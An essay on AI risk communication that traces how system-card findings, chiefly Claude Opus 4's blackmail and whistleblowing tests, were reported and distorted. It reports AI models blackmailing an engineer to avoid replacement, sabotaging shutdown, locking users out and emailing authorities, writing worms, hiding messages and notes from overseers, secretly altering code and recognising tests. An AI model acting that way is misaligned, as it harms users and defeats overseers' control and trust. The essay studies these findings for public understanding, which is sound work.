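# Transparency and context in communicating AI risk: how partial disclosure changes what the public and experts conclude

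## How test results on AI systems reach the public

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and several publish the results. These reports are long and technical, and most people learn of them from a news story, a headline or a social media comment. The public's beliefs about the risks of AI therefore depend partly on what companies choose to publish and how others describe it.

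An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests, their results and the developer's judgement of the risks. Many of the results that make news concern *misalignment*, which is behaviour that departs from what an AI system's developer or user intended. Such behaviour is a test result if researchers built the situation in which it appeared. An *incident* is an unstaged event in which a system acted outside its intended bounds.

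*Disclosure* means an organisation publishes a finding about its own system. *Context* means the facts a reader needs to draw the right conclusion from that finding: the test set-up, the comparison with other models, the limits of the test, and the *denominator*, which is the total number of trials or uses that researchers checked for an event.

### One finding on its way out

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model named Claude Opus 4. During testing, researchers had put the model in fictional situations where its user was doing something egregiously wrong. They gave it a command line, which let it operate a computer by typing, and included a phrase like "take initiative" in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Under those conditions the model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails with evidence of the wrongdoing to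 journalists and law enforcement.

The people who run an experiment know nearly all of its context, including the prompts and the runs in which nothing happened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) states the finding and its conditions (the wrongdoing, the command line, the instruction) in one sentence on page 23. Anthropic added that earlier models had done the same thing less readily, and it advised users to be careful with instructions of this kind. But this summary uses the word "frequently" instead of giving a rate, so a reader cannot tell whether the model acted in a third of the runs or in nearly all of them.

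Companies often publish a post, between the model's card and the press coverage, that introduces a product as well as reporting a finding. An early example is OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. The post showed fluent samples. Further down, it said that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics. A footnote added that staff had picked the samples by hand but did not think they were too unrepresentative.

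News stories have even less room for detail. The journalist Sharon Goldman wrote in her Fortune column *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025) that Claude, in a test, acted as a whistleblower and alerted authorities to "unethical" use. She mentioned the test but left out the model's command-line access and the instruction to take initiative. Some reporters include more context. Quartz, for example, quoted Anthropic's overall judgement that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

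Headline writers that week chose other findings from the same card. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*. In the story, the reporter explained that the emails in the blackmail scenario were fictional, and that the outside group which had found the most deception examined an early version of the model. The headline included neither fact, and many people see only the headline.

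Goldman reported that Anthropic drew a great deal of backlash on social media over the model's "ratting behavior". By this point the finding was circulating without its conditions, and someone who read only the posts would conclude that Claude reports its users. Page 23 would instead lead a reader to conclude that anyone who gives an AI agent control of a computer should be cautious about also telling it to act boldly.

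People also used a different name for the finding at almost every step. Anthropic listed it under "high-agency behavior", Goldman wrote of a whistleblower, and people online wrote of a rat. This is *framing*, the choice of words, emphasis and order in presenting the same facts. None of these names is false, but each implies a judgement about whether the model did well or badly.

A short account of a finding can keep the conditions under which it occurred. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *System Card* that the model would "snitch on you" if you told it to take initiative and then behaved atrociously. The line is a joke and "snitch" is a loaded word, but it includes two of the three conditions. It is also an example of *expert commentary*, which is what people with relevant knowledge say publicly about a finding they did not publish themselves. Because Willison had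 read the document and said the behavior was conditional, his one line gave readers a better account than most people got from the news.

### Left out, or dropped later

A reader who sees only the claim that an AI model informs on people can't tell whether the company withheld the test conditions or published them and someone else left them out. In *selective disclosure*, a company publishes some findings and omits, delays or buries others. In *context loss*, people who pass on a published finding leave out facts that the publisher supplied. The whistleblowing story is a clear example of context loss. As an example of delay, Goldman mentions that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model.

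The distinction matters because publishing more fixes selective disclosure but doesn't help when the overlooked fact was already published on page 23.

A caveat deep inside a very long report is harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to page 245. In the introduction, on page 10, the company judged the model its best-aligned so far "by essentially all available measures". A section starting on page 131 covers whether the model registers that researchers are testing it without saying so in its written reasoning. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an essay that retells Anthropic's documents for general readers, the model's internal activity showed signs of this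 in about 29% of tests. The introduction does not mention this finding, although it bears directly on the judgement on page 10, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

Anthropic disclosed the caveat under a heading that appears in the contents list. In the introduction, the company also warns that its present methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems. But a fact that only the most patient readers will reach can have about as little effect as one that nobody published, so the definition of selective disclosure includes burying information.

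A workable test for whether a caveat belongs in the summary is whether it would change what someone who reads only the summary concludes. By this test, the sentence about test awareness should have been on page 10. Its omission seems a minor fault, since the essay raised the issue with a general audience within the week. Anyone who has read page 131 and still repeats "best-aligned" without the caveat is causing context loss.

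Critics who say that findings were buried can misstate where they appear. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, another essay on the same model, credits Anthropic with disclosing the problems but places the evidence "past page 200" of a 303-page card. According to the card's contents list, the whole alignment assessment, including the material on test awareness, ends by page 145. The 303-page count probably includes Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate document with the same date.

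Sometimes a summary disagrees with the full text because of a simple error. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had listed alignment risk as "low", while the body of the report listed it as "very low". The error made the models sound riskier than the company believed they were, so it did not hide any risk, but anyone who read only the summary came away with the wrong rating.

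### From two pages to several hundred

Model cards were originally meant to be one to two pages long. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish one with every trained model. The proposal was a response to systems such as face recognition, whose errors fell hardest on particular groups and were discovered only after release, when the people affected complained. Each card would state what the model was for, which uses were out of scope, and how well it performed for different groups of people. The template ended with a section called "Caveats and Recommendations", so it included a place for context from the start. Model cards later became common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 of them and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

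In February 2019, OpenAI described what its language model GPT-2 could do and published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and called this approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In May 2019, it used the term *staged release* for releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study the effects of each before the next was released. It then made a larger version public and shared two still larger ones, including the full model, with selected partners.

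Publishing findings about a model is different from releasing the model, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI published its findings about GPT-2 but postponed the model's release. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers in the field had reacted mostly negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. This suspicion appeared about a day after the announcement, and companies that announce dangers in their own products have faced it ever since.

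The name "system card" came into use a few years later. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype that explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta argued that a new kind of document was needed because a product usually combines several models with other software, so a card for one model doesn't explain what the product does. The company wanted both experts and non-experts to understand the system card, but acknowledged that this was difficult because adding or deleting a single word could make a simplified technical explanation wrong.

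OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, was inspired by both kinds of card. It covered both the model and the safeguards around it (usage policies, access controls, monitoring). OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts to understand the risks.

The cards then grew longer. Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 shared a card of about 120 pages, which Willison estimated was nearly three times as long as the one for their predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the increase came from new subjects. Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time, along with an assessment of whether the model might have a welfare of its own. The card for Mythos Preview, published eleven months later, had 245 pages, or about 300 with its companion report. That is more than a hundred times the length Mitchell and her colleagues had asked for. The cards are longer because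 the models can do more, so there is more to test. Specialists would object to most of the cuts that general readers would welcome.

### Who reads them, and for what

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, lists seven kinds of reader for its two-page model summaries, from developers comparing products to people whom a model's decisions might harm. The list for findings about misalignment would be somewhat different.

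Users need to know whether the finding applies to anything they do, which depends mostly on the test conditions. Journalists have to condense, so they need the test set-up, the number and the comparison with earlier models close enough together to fit in one short quote.

Officials deciding whether to intervene need to know how sure a company is about a model's risk. Axios reported that Anthropic had classed Claude Opus 4 at Level 3 on its four-level scale, meaning "significantly higher risk". In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires Level 3 safeguards, and that it had applied them as a provisional precaution because it could not rule this out.

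Researchers need enough detail about a test's method to find fault with it. Apollo Research, the outside group that Axios mentioned, had advised against releasing the version of Claude Opus 4 that it examined. Anthropic published this advice along with reasons to discount it. Apollo had tested an early version with a known defect, and most of the tests used prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Both the advice and the reasons for discounting it belong in the record, but only readers with time and training can weigh them.

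Rival developers read cards for comparison, and they also watch how the public treats a company that publishes bad news. Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product manager, told Goldman that the company hoped its openness would press other laboratories to improve. Goldman thought the backlash might instead discourage them from being open. Fortune (2025) had noted a few days earlier that Google and OpenAI were already drawing criticism for late or missing cards, and in April OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a "frontier" model.

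Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quoted, said the people who need this information are people like him, a minority who try to keep track of where the technology is going. He is probably right about who can use a 120-page document, but he leaves out everyone else who will hear about it.

Goldman argued that companies breed mistrust and obstruct efforts to deal with the risks when they hide test results. But if every result turns into a headline about a machine gone rogue, people start to wonder whether their chatbot is plotting against them, even though the plotting took place in a fictional scenario. She asked for more transparency, with the context the public needs to understand it. She did not claim to know how to achieve this, and wrote that "so far, no one seems to have figured out how to do both."

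## The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 and how it was reported

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The card describes the blackmail test in three paragraphs on page 27, and most of the later disagreement about the test is about details in those paragraphs.

### What Anthropic tested

Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new AI system. Others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

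The best-known result, blackmail in 84% of runs, comes from one version of this scenario. In that version the emails stated that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable, which gave the model comparatively little reason to object to its successor. Anthropic found a higher rate when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, so 84% is neither the highest rate it saw nor an average over all the versions. Earlier models also blackmailed in "a noticeable fraction of episodes". Anthropic didn't give the exact rate in the card for either of these findings.

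Anthropic also reported that the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. Researchers had to remove those options to elicit the blackmail.

The summary on pages 22 and 23 makes the problem seem smaller. Anthropic wrote that the model "sometimes" takes extremely harmful actions when it has no ethical means available and the prompt tells it to think about its long-term goals. It called such actions "rare and difficult to elicit". This is compatible with the 84% blackmail rate, because it was difficult to find a scenario that worked, but once researchers had one, the model blackmailed in most runs. Still, "sometimes" is an odd word for 84%, and the number and its condition would have fitted into the same bullet point.

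The summary does include two facts in the model's favour: the model nearly always described its actions openly, and Anthropic saw no sign of the tendency in ordinary use.

In its overall judgement on page 25, Anthropic reported concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" but did not believe that this amounted to a major new risk. It reasoned that the model had no coherent misaligned tendencies, generally preferred safe behaviour and was poor at pursuing misaligned aims on its own. But it added that the model was more capable than its predecessors and that people would probably give it more powerful tools, "implying some potential increase in risk". Anthropic also described the whole assessment as a first-time pilot.

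### Six news stories

Any reporter who opened the card could find the facts above. Axios and Quartz covered the test soon after the release, as did the BBC in *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, and Shibu (2025) for Entrepreneur in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*. The games magazine PC Gamer ran *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. All six articles mention the planned replacement and the affair, but they differ in which other details they include.

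| Fact in the system card | Who kept it | Who dropped or changed it | What a reader would wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting was fictional | Axios, BBC, Nolan, Quartz, Shibu | PC Gamer called it a test but did not mention the made-up company | A real engineer received a threat |
| The prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals | BBC, Nolan, PC Gamer | Axios and Shibu dropped it; Quartz wrote that the model had to consider "its next steps" | The model began to think about its survival with no encouragement |
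| The model had only two options | BBC, Nolan, Quartz, Shibu | Axios, PC Gamer | The model passed over harmless alternatives |
| The model blackmailed in 84% of runs | PC Gamer, Shibu | Axios wrote "multiple occasions", Nolan "most"; the BBC and Quartz quoted "often" | It happened in a few freak runs (from "multiple occasions") |
| The 84% applies where the replacement shares the model's values | PC Gamer, in part: it noted a higher rate when values differ | Shibu; the other four gave no figure | The 84% covers every version of the test |
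| The model prefers ethical means when it has them | BBC, Nolan; Axios in part ("less drastic efforts") | PC Gamer, Quartz, Shibu | Blackmail is the model's first resort |
| Anthropic saw no major new risk, but some potential increase | Quartz in full; BBC the reassuring half | Nolan, PC Gamer, Shibu; Axios quoted executives' assurances instead | The developer thought it was releasing a new kind of danger |

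Of the six stories, two gave the 84% blackmail rate from the test and two others gave Anthropic's overall judgement, which showed how worried the company was, but none gave both. Lack of space explains little of this, since the BBC fitted five of the seven facts, at least in part, into a short story for a general audience.

Some of the mistakes made the model look safer than the card did. Quartz quoted Anthropic as saying that the blackmail results "show up only in exceptional circumstances", but Anthropic wrote those words about a different test, in which the model tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. The BBC reported that the concerning behaviours "did not represent fresh risks", when Anthropic had said only that there was no *major* new risk.

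Other mistakes made Claude Opus 4 look more dangerous. Axios quoted Apollo Research saying it had seen an early version try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. The quotation left out the next clause, in which Apollo said all these attempts would likely have failed in practice. PC Gamer's headline applied Apollo's finding on strategic deception to Claude without mentioning the early version, though the article mentioned it later. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model but believed, based on similar scenarios, that it behaved roughly like other models already in use.

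Entrepreneur's headline made the strongest claim: "New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down". "Will likely" presents a result from a constructed scenario as a forecast, and "you" applies it to the reader. Closing a chat window differs from the test scenario, in which the model had access to an inbox containing evidence that the person shutting it down was having an affair. Shibu reported both that the behaviour was "rare and difficult to elicit" and that it occurred 84% of the time, but didn't explain how both could be true.

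### The whistleblowing test and a deleted post

Journalists dropped most of the context around the blackmail test. With the whistleblowing test, an Anthropic employee dropped some of it before they did.

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that if Claude Opus 4 thought its user was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. He mentioned command-line tools but not the instruction to take initiative. VentureBeat collected the replies. One developer said language models commonly mistake a recipe for spicy mayo for something dangerous, and asked why anyone would use such a tool. Ben Hyak, who runs a company that monitors AI products, wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer.

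Bowman then rewrote the post to mention the prompting style and the unlimited access to tools. He said he had deleted the original because people were pulling it out of context, and that the behaviour was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". VentureBeat, which had also called it a feature, corrected its article.

In a long example on pages 43 and 44 of the card, the model was working as an assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company when it found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the US Food and Drug Administration. Before the simulated user could step in, it emailed the agency and a government inspector general, copying a financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news organisation. The model's system prompt contained instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with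 routine procedures. Anthropic called this prompt "moderately leading" and said that subtler prompts had led to similar, somewhat less extreme actions.

That remark is hard to reconcile with Bowman's reassurance. In his rewritten post, he described the prompting style as "unusual but not super exotic", but in his follow-up he referred to "very unusual instructions". Giving an AI agent an email account and telling it to act boldly is not a very strange thing for a business to do. His first post made the behaviour sound automatic, and his correction probably went a little too far the other way.

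Page 45 has a better number than any the press used, because it comes with a count, a denominator and a comparison between models. Anthropic had an AI "auditor" hold 414 test conversations with each of several models, then ran a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) over them to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. The classifier found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests a moderate increase in Opus 4 over earlier models. Anthropic said the absolute values depended on its "largely-arbitrary" choice of instructions for the auditor, because the model won't report wrongdoing unless someone puts it in a scenario that contains wrongdoing, but it thought comparisons between models should generally still be informative.

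### What the 84% estimates

The same warning applies to the blackmail figure, and a little probability makes it exact. Let S be a session in which every condition of the test holds: the model has access to the emails, learns of its replacement, holds a secret about the person responsible, has a prompt that directs it to its long-term goals, and has no other way to influence the outcome. The chance of blackmail in a random session is then

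P(blackmail) = P(S) × P(blackmail given S) + P(not S) × P(blackmail given not S).

The 84% is an estimate of P(blackmail given S). It carries no information about P(S), which is how often such a session occurs.

Suppose that one session in ten million met every condition (all the frequencies here are invented for illustration). Out of a hundred million sessions, ten would meet the conditions, and the expected number of blackmail attempts would be 8.4. If the conditions arose in one session in a hundred thousand, the expected number would be 840, and at one in ten billion it would be 0.0084. The test result is 84% in all three cases, but the rate in use varies by a factor of a hundred thousand.

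The second half of the formula also matters, because it covers nearly all sessions. Anthropic saw no sign of this behaviour in ordinary contexts, which suggests that P(blackmail given not S) is very small, but it may still be too large to ignore. With the first invented frequency, a rate of one in ten million among all the other sessions would add ten attempts per hundred million sessions, more than the 8.4 from the scenario.

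Nobody outside Anthropic can supply these numbers, and the system card does not suggest that Anthropic could either. It gives no count of real sessions that resembled the test. Such a count would be hard to make because someone would have to decide how closely a session must resemble the test to be included. How often the test's conditions occur also changes over time. Few people let an AI model run their email in early 2025, and some of the conditions become more common as more companies start doing so.

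Even P(blackmail given S) is less certain than the 84% figure suggests. Anthropic did not say how many runs produced it. With 100 runs, the margin of sampling error would be about seven percentage points either way, and with 1,000 about two. That margin covers only repeated runs with the same invented emails. A real situation would differ in many details, which might change how the model responds.

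The test does not show how often its scenario occurs in real use. Readers would have to assume that the scenario is common to conclude from the 84% that Claude is likely to blackmail its users, or that it never happens to conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

### Sixteen models in June

Soon after the release, Aengus Lynch, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X, "We see blackmail across all frontier models". Both the BBC and Shibu quoted him. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study that tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Fortune (2025) reported the blackmail rates for five of them.

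| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Fortune called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, but it must have meant the lowest of these five, because VentureBeat reported a range from 65% to 96% for leading models. Some models scored well below 65%. According to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, a news story that survives in a repost, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick resorted to blackmail only after Anthropic adapted the main scenario, and then 12% of the time. The same story says OpenAI's reasoning models, which consider the company's safety practices before they answer, scored markedly lower. The June study supports the claim that the behaviour is widespread, but Lynch's "all frontier models"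 was too strong.

Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was 84% in May and 96% in June, most likely because the test scenarios differed. VentureBeat tied the June rates to a scenario with a conflict over goals, whereas the 84% came from a version in which the successor shared the model's values. Anthropic had already reported in the system card that blackmail was more common when values differed. A reader who saw both numbers without their conditions might think the model had got worse in a month.

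Anthropic also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 wrote that the scenario was real with runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested. It blackmailed far more often when it said the scenario was real. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction, and raises the possibility that tests understate what a model would do in a real situation. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives its behaviour. In the May card, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4's written reasoning often omitted important information that influenced what it did.

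### The objection that the test is contrived

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that studies of this type are prone to over-interpretation. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and description, and never set out a strong theory of what they were looking for. They see a risk of the same mistakes in research on scheming and recommend ways to make it more rigorous. Their institute does this kind of work itself, and Quartz reported that it was one of two government bodies that tested Claude Opus 4 before its release.

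The charge of attributing human traits to models applies most clearly to the news coverage. Axios wrote that the model could "conceal intentions", and VentureBeat that the models in the June study "deliberately chose harmful actions". The researchers observed only text, in this case a threatening message inside a made-up company. The message might reflect something like a goal of survival. It might also reflect the scenario's plot, since a model trained on human writing has seen many stories in which a threatened character discovers a secret about the person responsible. Both explanations predict blackmail in this scenario, but they make different predictions about scenarios that don't resemble those stories.

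The blackmail test is less open to the charge of relying on anecdote, because Anthropic reported a rate over repeated runs. But the system card describes only one deliberate change to the scenario, in the successor's values. It does not report how often the model blackmailed without the instruction to consider its goals, or when it had an option besides blackmail and accepting replacement. Those comparisons would show how much of the 84% rate was due to the model and how much to the set-up.

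The usual reply is that the test was never meant to be typical. Nolan made this argument in her news story, calling the scenario "highly contrived" but saying it still demonstrates that the model is capable of unethical strategic reasoning when it has survival-like objectives and no ethical options. This answers people who say the result is meaningless, because a single run, however artificial, is enough to refute the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone. Developers have good reason to look for such cases in a made-up company before a customer encounters one in a real company.

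The reply does not establish how *often* a model will do this, so the objection still holds for claims about frequency. When Anthropic discussed Apollo's findings in the May card, it said that artificial elements, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but that the large increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same tests was still "highly concerning". That seems the right way to treat the blackmail result as well. If two models face the same contrived scenario and one of them blackmails far more often, the contrivance alone cannot explain the difference. Unfortunately, Anthropic reports in the card that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more than earlier models but gives no rates for them.

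### The finding in 2026

In February 2026, nine months after the system card came out, a clip of an Anthropic policy executive spread online and brought the blackmail finding to a new audience. Anthropic had released several newer models by then, so a viewer who had never heard of the test could easily mistake the old result for news about a current model.

In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of what had caused the blackmail behaviour and claimed that its newer models no longer show it. The blackmail section of the 2025 card had given no cause, but the card describes a related problem elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI that Anthropic had used in an earlier experiment. About 150,000 transcripts from that experiment had ended up in the model's training data without the system prompts explaining that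 the setting was fictional. Anthropic concluded that the model had learned to fill in the missing information itself. It largely fixed the problem with additional training data, and judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly.

Like the 84% figure, the claim about newer models is about test results. If a model never blackmails in the original scenario, its developer may have removed the tendency, or may have trained the model on situations so similar to the test that its behaviour improved only in those. The model may also recognise the test. By May 2026 this scenario was among the most widely discussed in AI safety, and Claude Mythos Preview had already shown signs of recognising tests without saying so. Low blackmail rates in new scenarios with different details would be the strongest support for the claim.

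Anthropic published similar findings in a 2026 update, which describes four more failures in simulations: AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information. The opening summary says these "are not real-world incidents" and calls them early warning signs. In the 2025 card, by contrast, a full description of the fictional set-up did not appear until page 27.

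## The argument for full disclosure

Anthropic could have left the blackmail test out of its system card, and most of the alarming headlines of May 2025 would never have appeared. *Full disclosure* is the norm that a developer publishes all its safety-relevant findings, including the unfavourable ones, and withholds only details that would themselves enable harm. The argument for it has five premises:

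1. People outside a developer must make decisions that depend on what its systems do.
2. They cannot learn this without the developer's findings.
3. A developer that chooses what to publish will choose in its own favour.
4. Published failures help other developers find and fix the same fault.
5. Publicity does less harm than concealment.

If these premises hold, developers should publish safety-relevant findings unless they have a reason to withhold them. The argument could still work if disclosure did not benefit other developers, but it would fail if publicity did more harm than concealment. The main philosophical objections concern whether it does.

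### Decisions that outsiders have to make

How AI systems behave matters both to a business deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its email and to a legislator deciding whether to vote for a new safety law. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper on outside scrutiny of large language models, argues that developers should not decide alone how to train, deploy and use these models, because the models' effects on society and the economy are so far-reaching.

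Developers have said much the same. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour by its models and promised to report such incidents more systematically. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), the company wrote that decisions about the future of AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". The same week, Anthropic announced that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that the model takes a task from prompt to finished result while a human mainly reviews the work. Scripps News reported that Anthropic presented this as a reason for more scrutiny, since models that speed up their own development could become harder for people to understand or control. A company that has made such a statement can hardly deny later that outsiders need the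 evidence, though the statement doesn't prove that they do.

One objection is that outsiders could judge developers by results and leave the test data to engineers. The political theorist Alfred Moore discusses an economic version of this objection in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018). Investors can check a fund's yearly returns, or they can make the manager explain the strategy. The economist Andrea Prat argued that requiring explanations produces worse returns, because a manager who must explain every choice will pick what looks sensible to the client over what works.

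Moore replies that judging by results fails when a decision is meant to prevent the outcome. Nobody can check a forecast of sea level in a hundred years against the result and then act on it in time. The same is true of the worst harms an AI system might cause. Customers can judge quite well by results when the faults are ordinary, such as a chatbot getting sums wrong, so the premise is strongest for severe risks.

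### Other ways of finding out

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), the security researcher Thorsten Holz supports the claim that outsiders depend on the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but wrote that outside those companies "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

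Outsiders can sometimes learn about AI risks without the developer's disclosure. OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites, and in September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts they had found on one of them, DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki with about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and a day after their report OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outsiders can also run their own tests. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities, found OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, according to Goldman.

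Palisade could test o3 because it had access to the model, and the wiki researchers could search a public website. Neither method works on an unreleased model inside a company. In one of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed, models in separate training samples exchanged messages through the company's internal software repository, where no outsider could have seen them.

A more serious objection is that auditors could see undisclosed information and use it to inform decisions without the developer publishing anything. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, including model internals, training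 processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They think public transparency isn't enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A commentary in Fortune in August 2026 backed a bill called the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would create a market for this kind of verification.

An auditor could examine the whole record of a blackmail test, including the runs in which nothing happened, and give an official a judgement without releasing any transcripts. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, boards, executives and some regulators receive the full audit report, but everyone else still receives a summarised or redacted version. A business deciding whether to connect its email to an agent would depend on that public version. The plan keeps publication but replaces some raw findings with a checked conclusion.

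Auditing is also weak at present. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The two highest are not yet technically feasible, and only at the top level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Because developers keep changing their systems, a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

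Outsiders depend on information that the developer holds, but they don't always need to see it themselves. Good auditing would reduce how much detail a developer has to publish. Until auditors have access to that information, outsiders have to rely more on the published findings.

### Whether developers choose in their own favour

The wiki episode is the clearest recent support for this premise. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that readers can rarely tell from public information whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". A developer that brings in outside testers can still substantially influence the timing and scope of their work and whether they publish it.

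None of this requires bad faith. People who have spent a year building a model may find the innocent explanation of a strange result more convincing than an outsider would. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to guard against "self-confirmation".

However, the companies have also published a good deal that hurt them. Anthropic volunteered the blackmail result. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about its six incidents at little risk, since they had no significant consequences. Under its new policy, an incident doesn't have to harm anyone or be part of a pattern for the company to report it.

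Publishing bad news can serve a company's interests, though. Readers may reward candour, and in 2019 some researchers suspected that OpenAI was using the supposed danger of GPT-2 as advertising. A frightening result from a test set in a fictional office can make a developer look careful and technically impressive, while a dull failure in a real customer's account only makes it look careless. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that developers always hide bad news. The argument only needs developers' interests to affect what they publish, because then the published findings are not a fair sample of what they know. In one economic theory, alert readers treat silence as bad news, which would limit how much a developer gains by staying silent.

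### Whether publication helps other developers

OpenAI made this case itself when it disclosed the six incidents. Financial Express quoted the company as saying that examples of misalignment may help identify problems other developers will face as their systems reach similar capabilities, and may reveal weaknesses in safeguards. The June 2025 blackmail study gives some reason to believe this, since models from several companies behaved in much the same way.

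Medicine offers a better-documented case. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) describes an outbreak of a severe gut infection that began in Hamburg in May 2011, affected about 4,000 people and killed more than 50. Scientists in Shenzhen and Hamburg analysed the bacterium and released a draft of its genome under an open licence. Other researchers across four continents assembled the genome within 24 hours and filed two dozen reports on a public site within a week. If the first team had shared the data only with colleagues it already knew, it would probably have missed some of the people who helped.

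A private channel for the largest AI companies to warn one another would be quick, but it would leave out universities and small developers, and nobody outside could check that the companies were using it.

The timing of a disclosure matters as much as the disclosure itself. Of the six incidents, OpenAI had discovered one on April 16 and three on May 25, but it published all six in mid-September. A developer training a similar model in June could not learn from those four. OpenAI has said it will publish incident reports sooner, even when it has not finished fixing the behaviour.

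### The precedent in computer security

Some findings would help attackers as well as developers. Computer security specialists have argued for decades about the same problem with *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that let someone break into a system. They use "full disclosure" in a more extreme sense, to mean publishing every technical detail of a flaw at once, sometimes with working attack code, whether or not the software's maker has a fix. The norm for AI developers does not require them to publish details of that kind.

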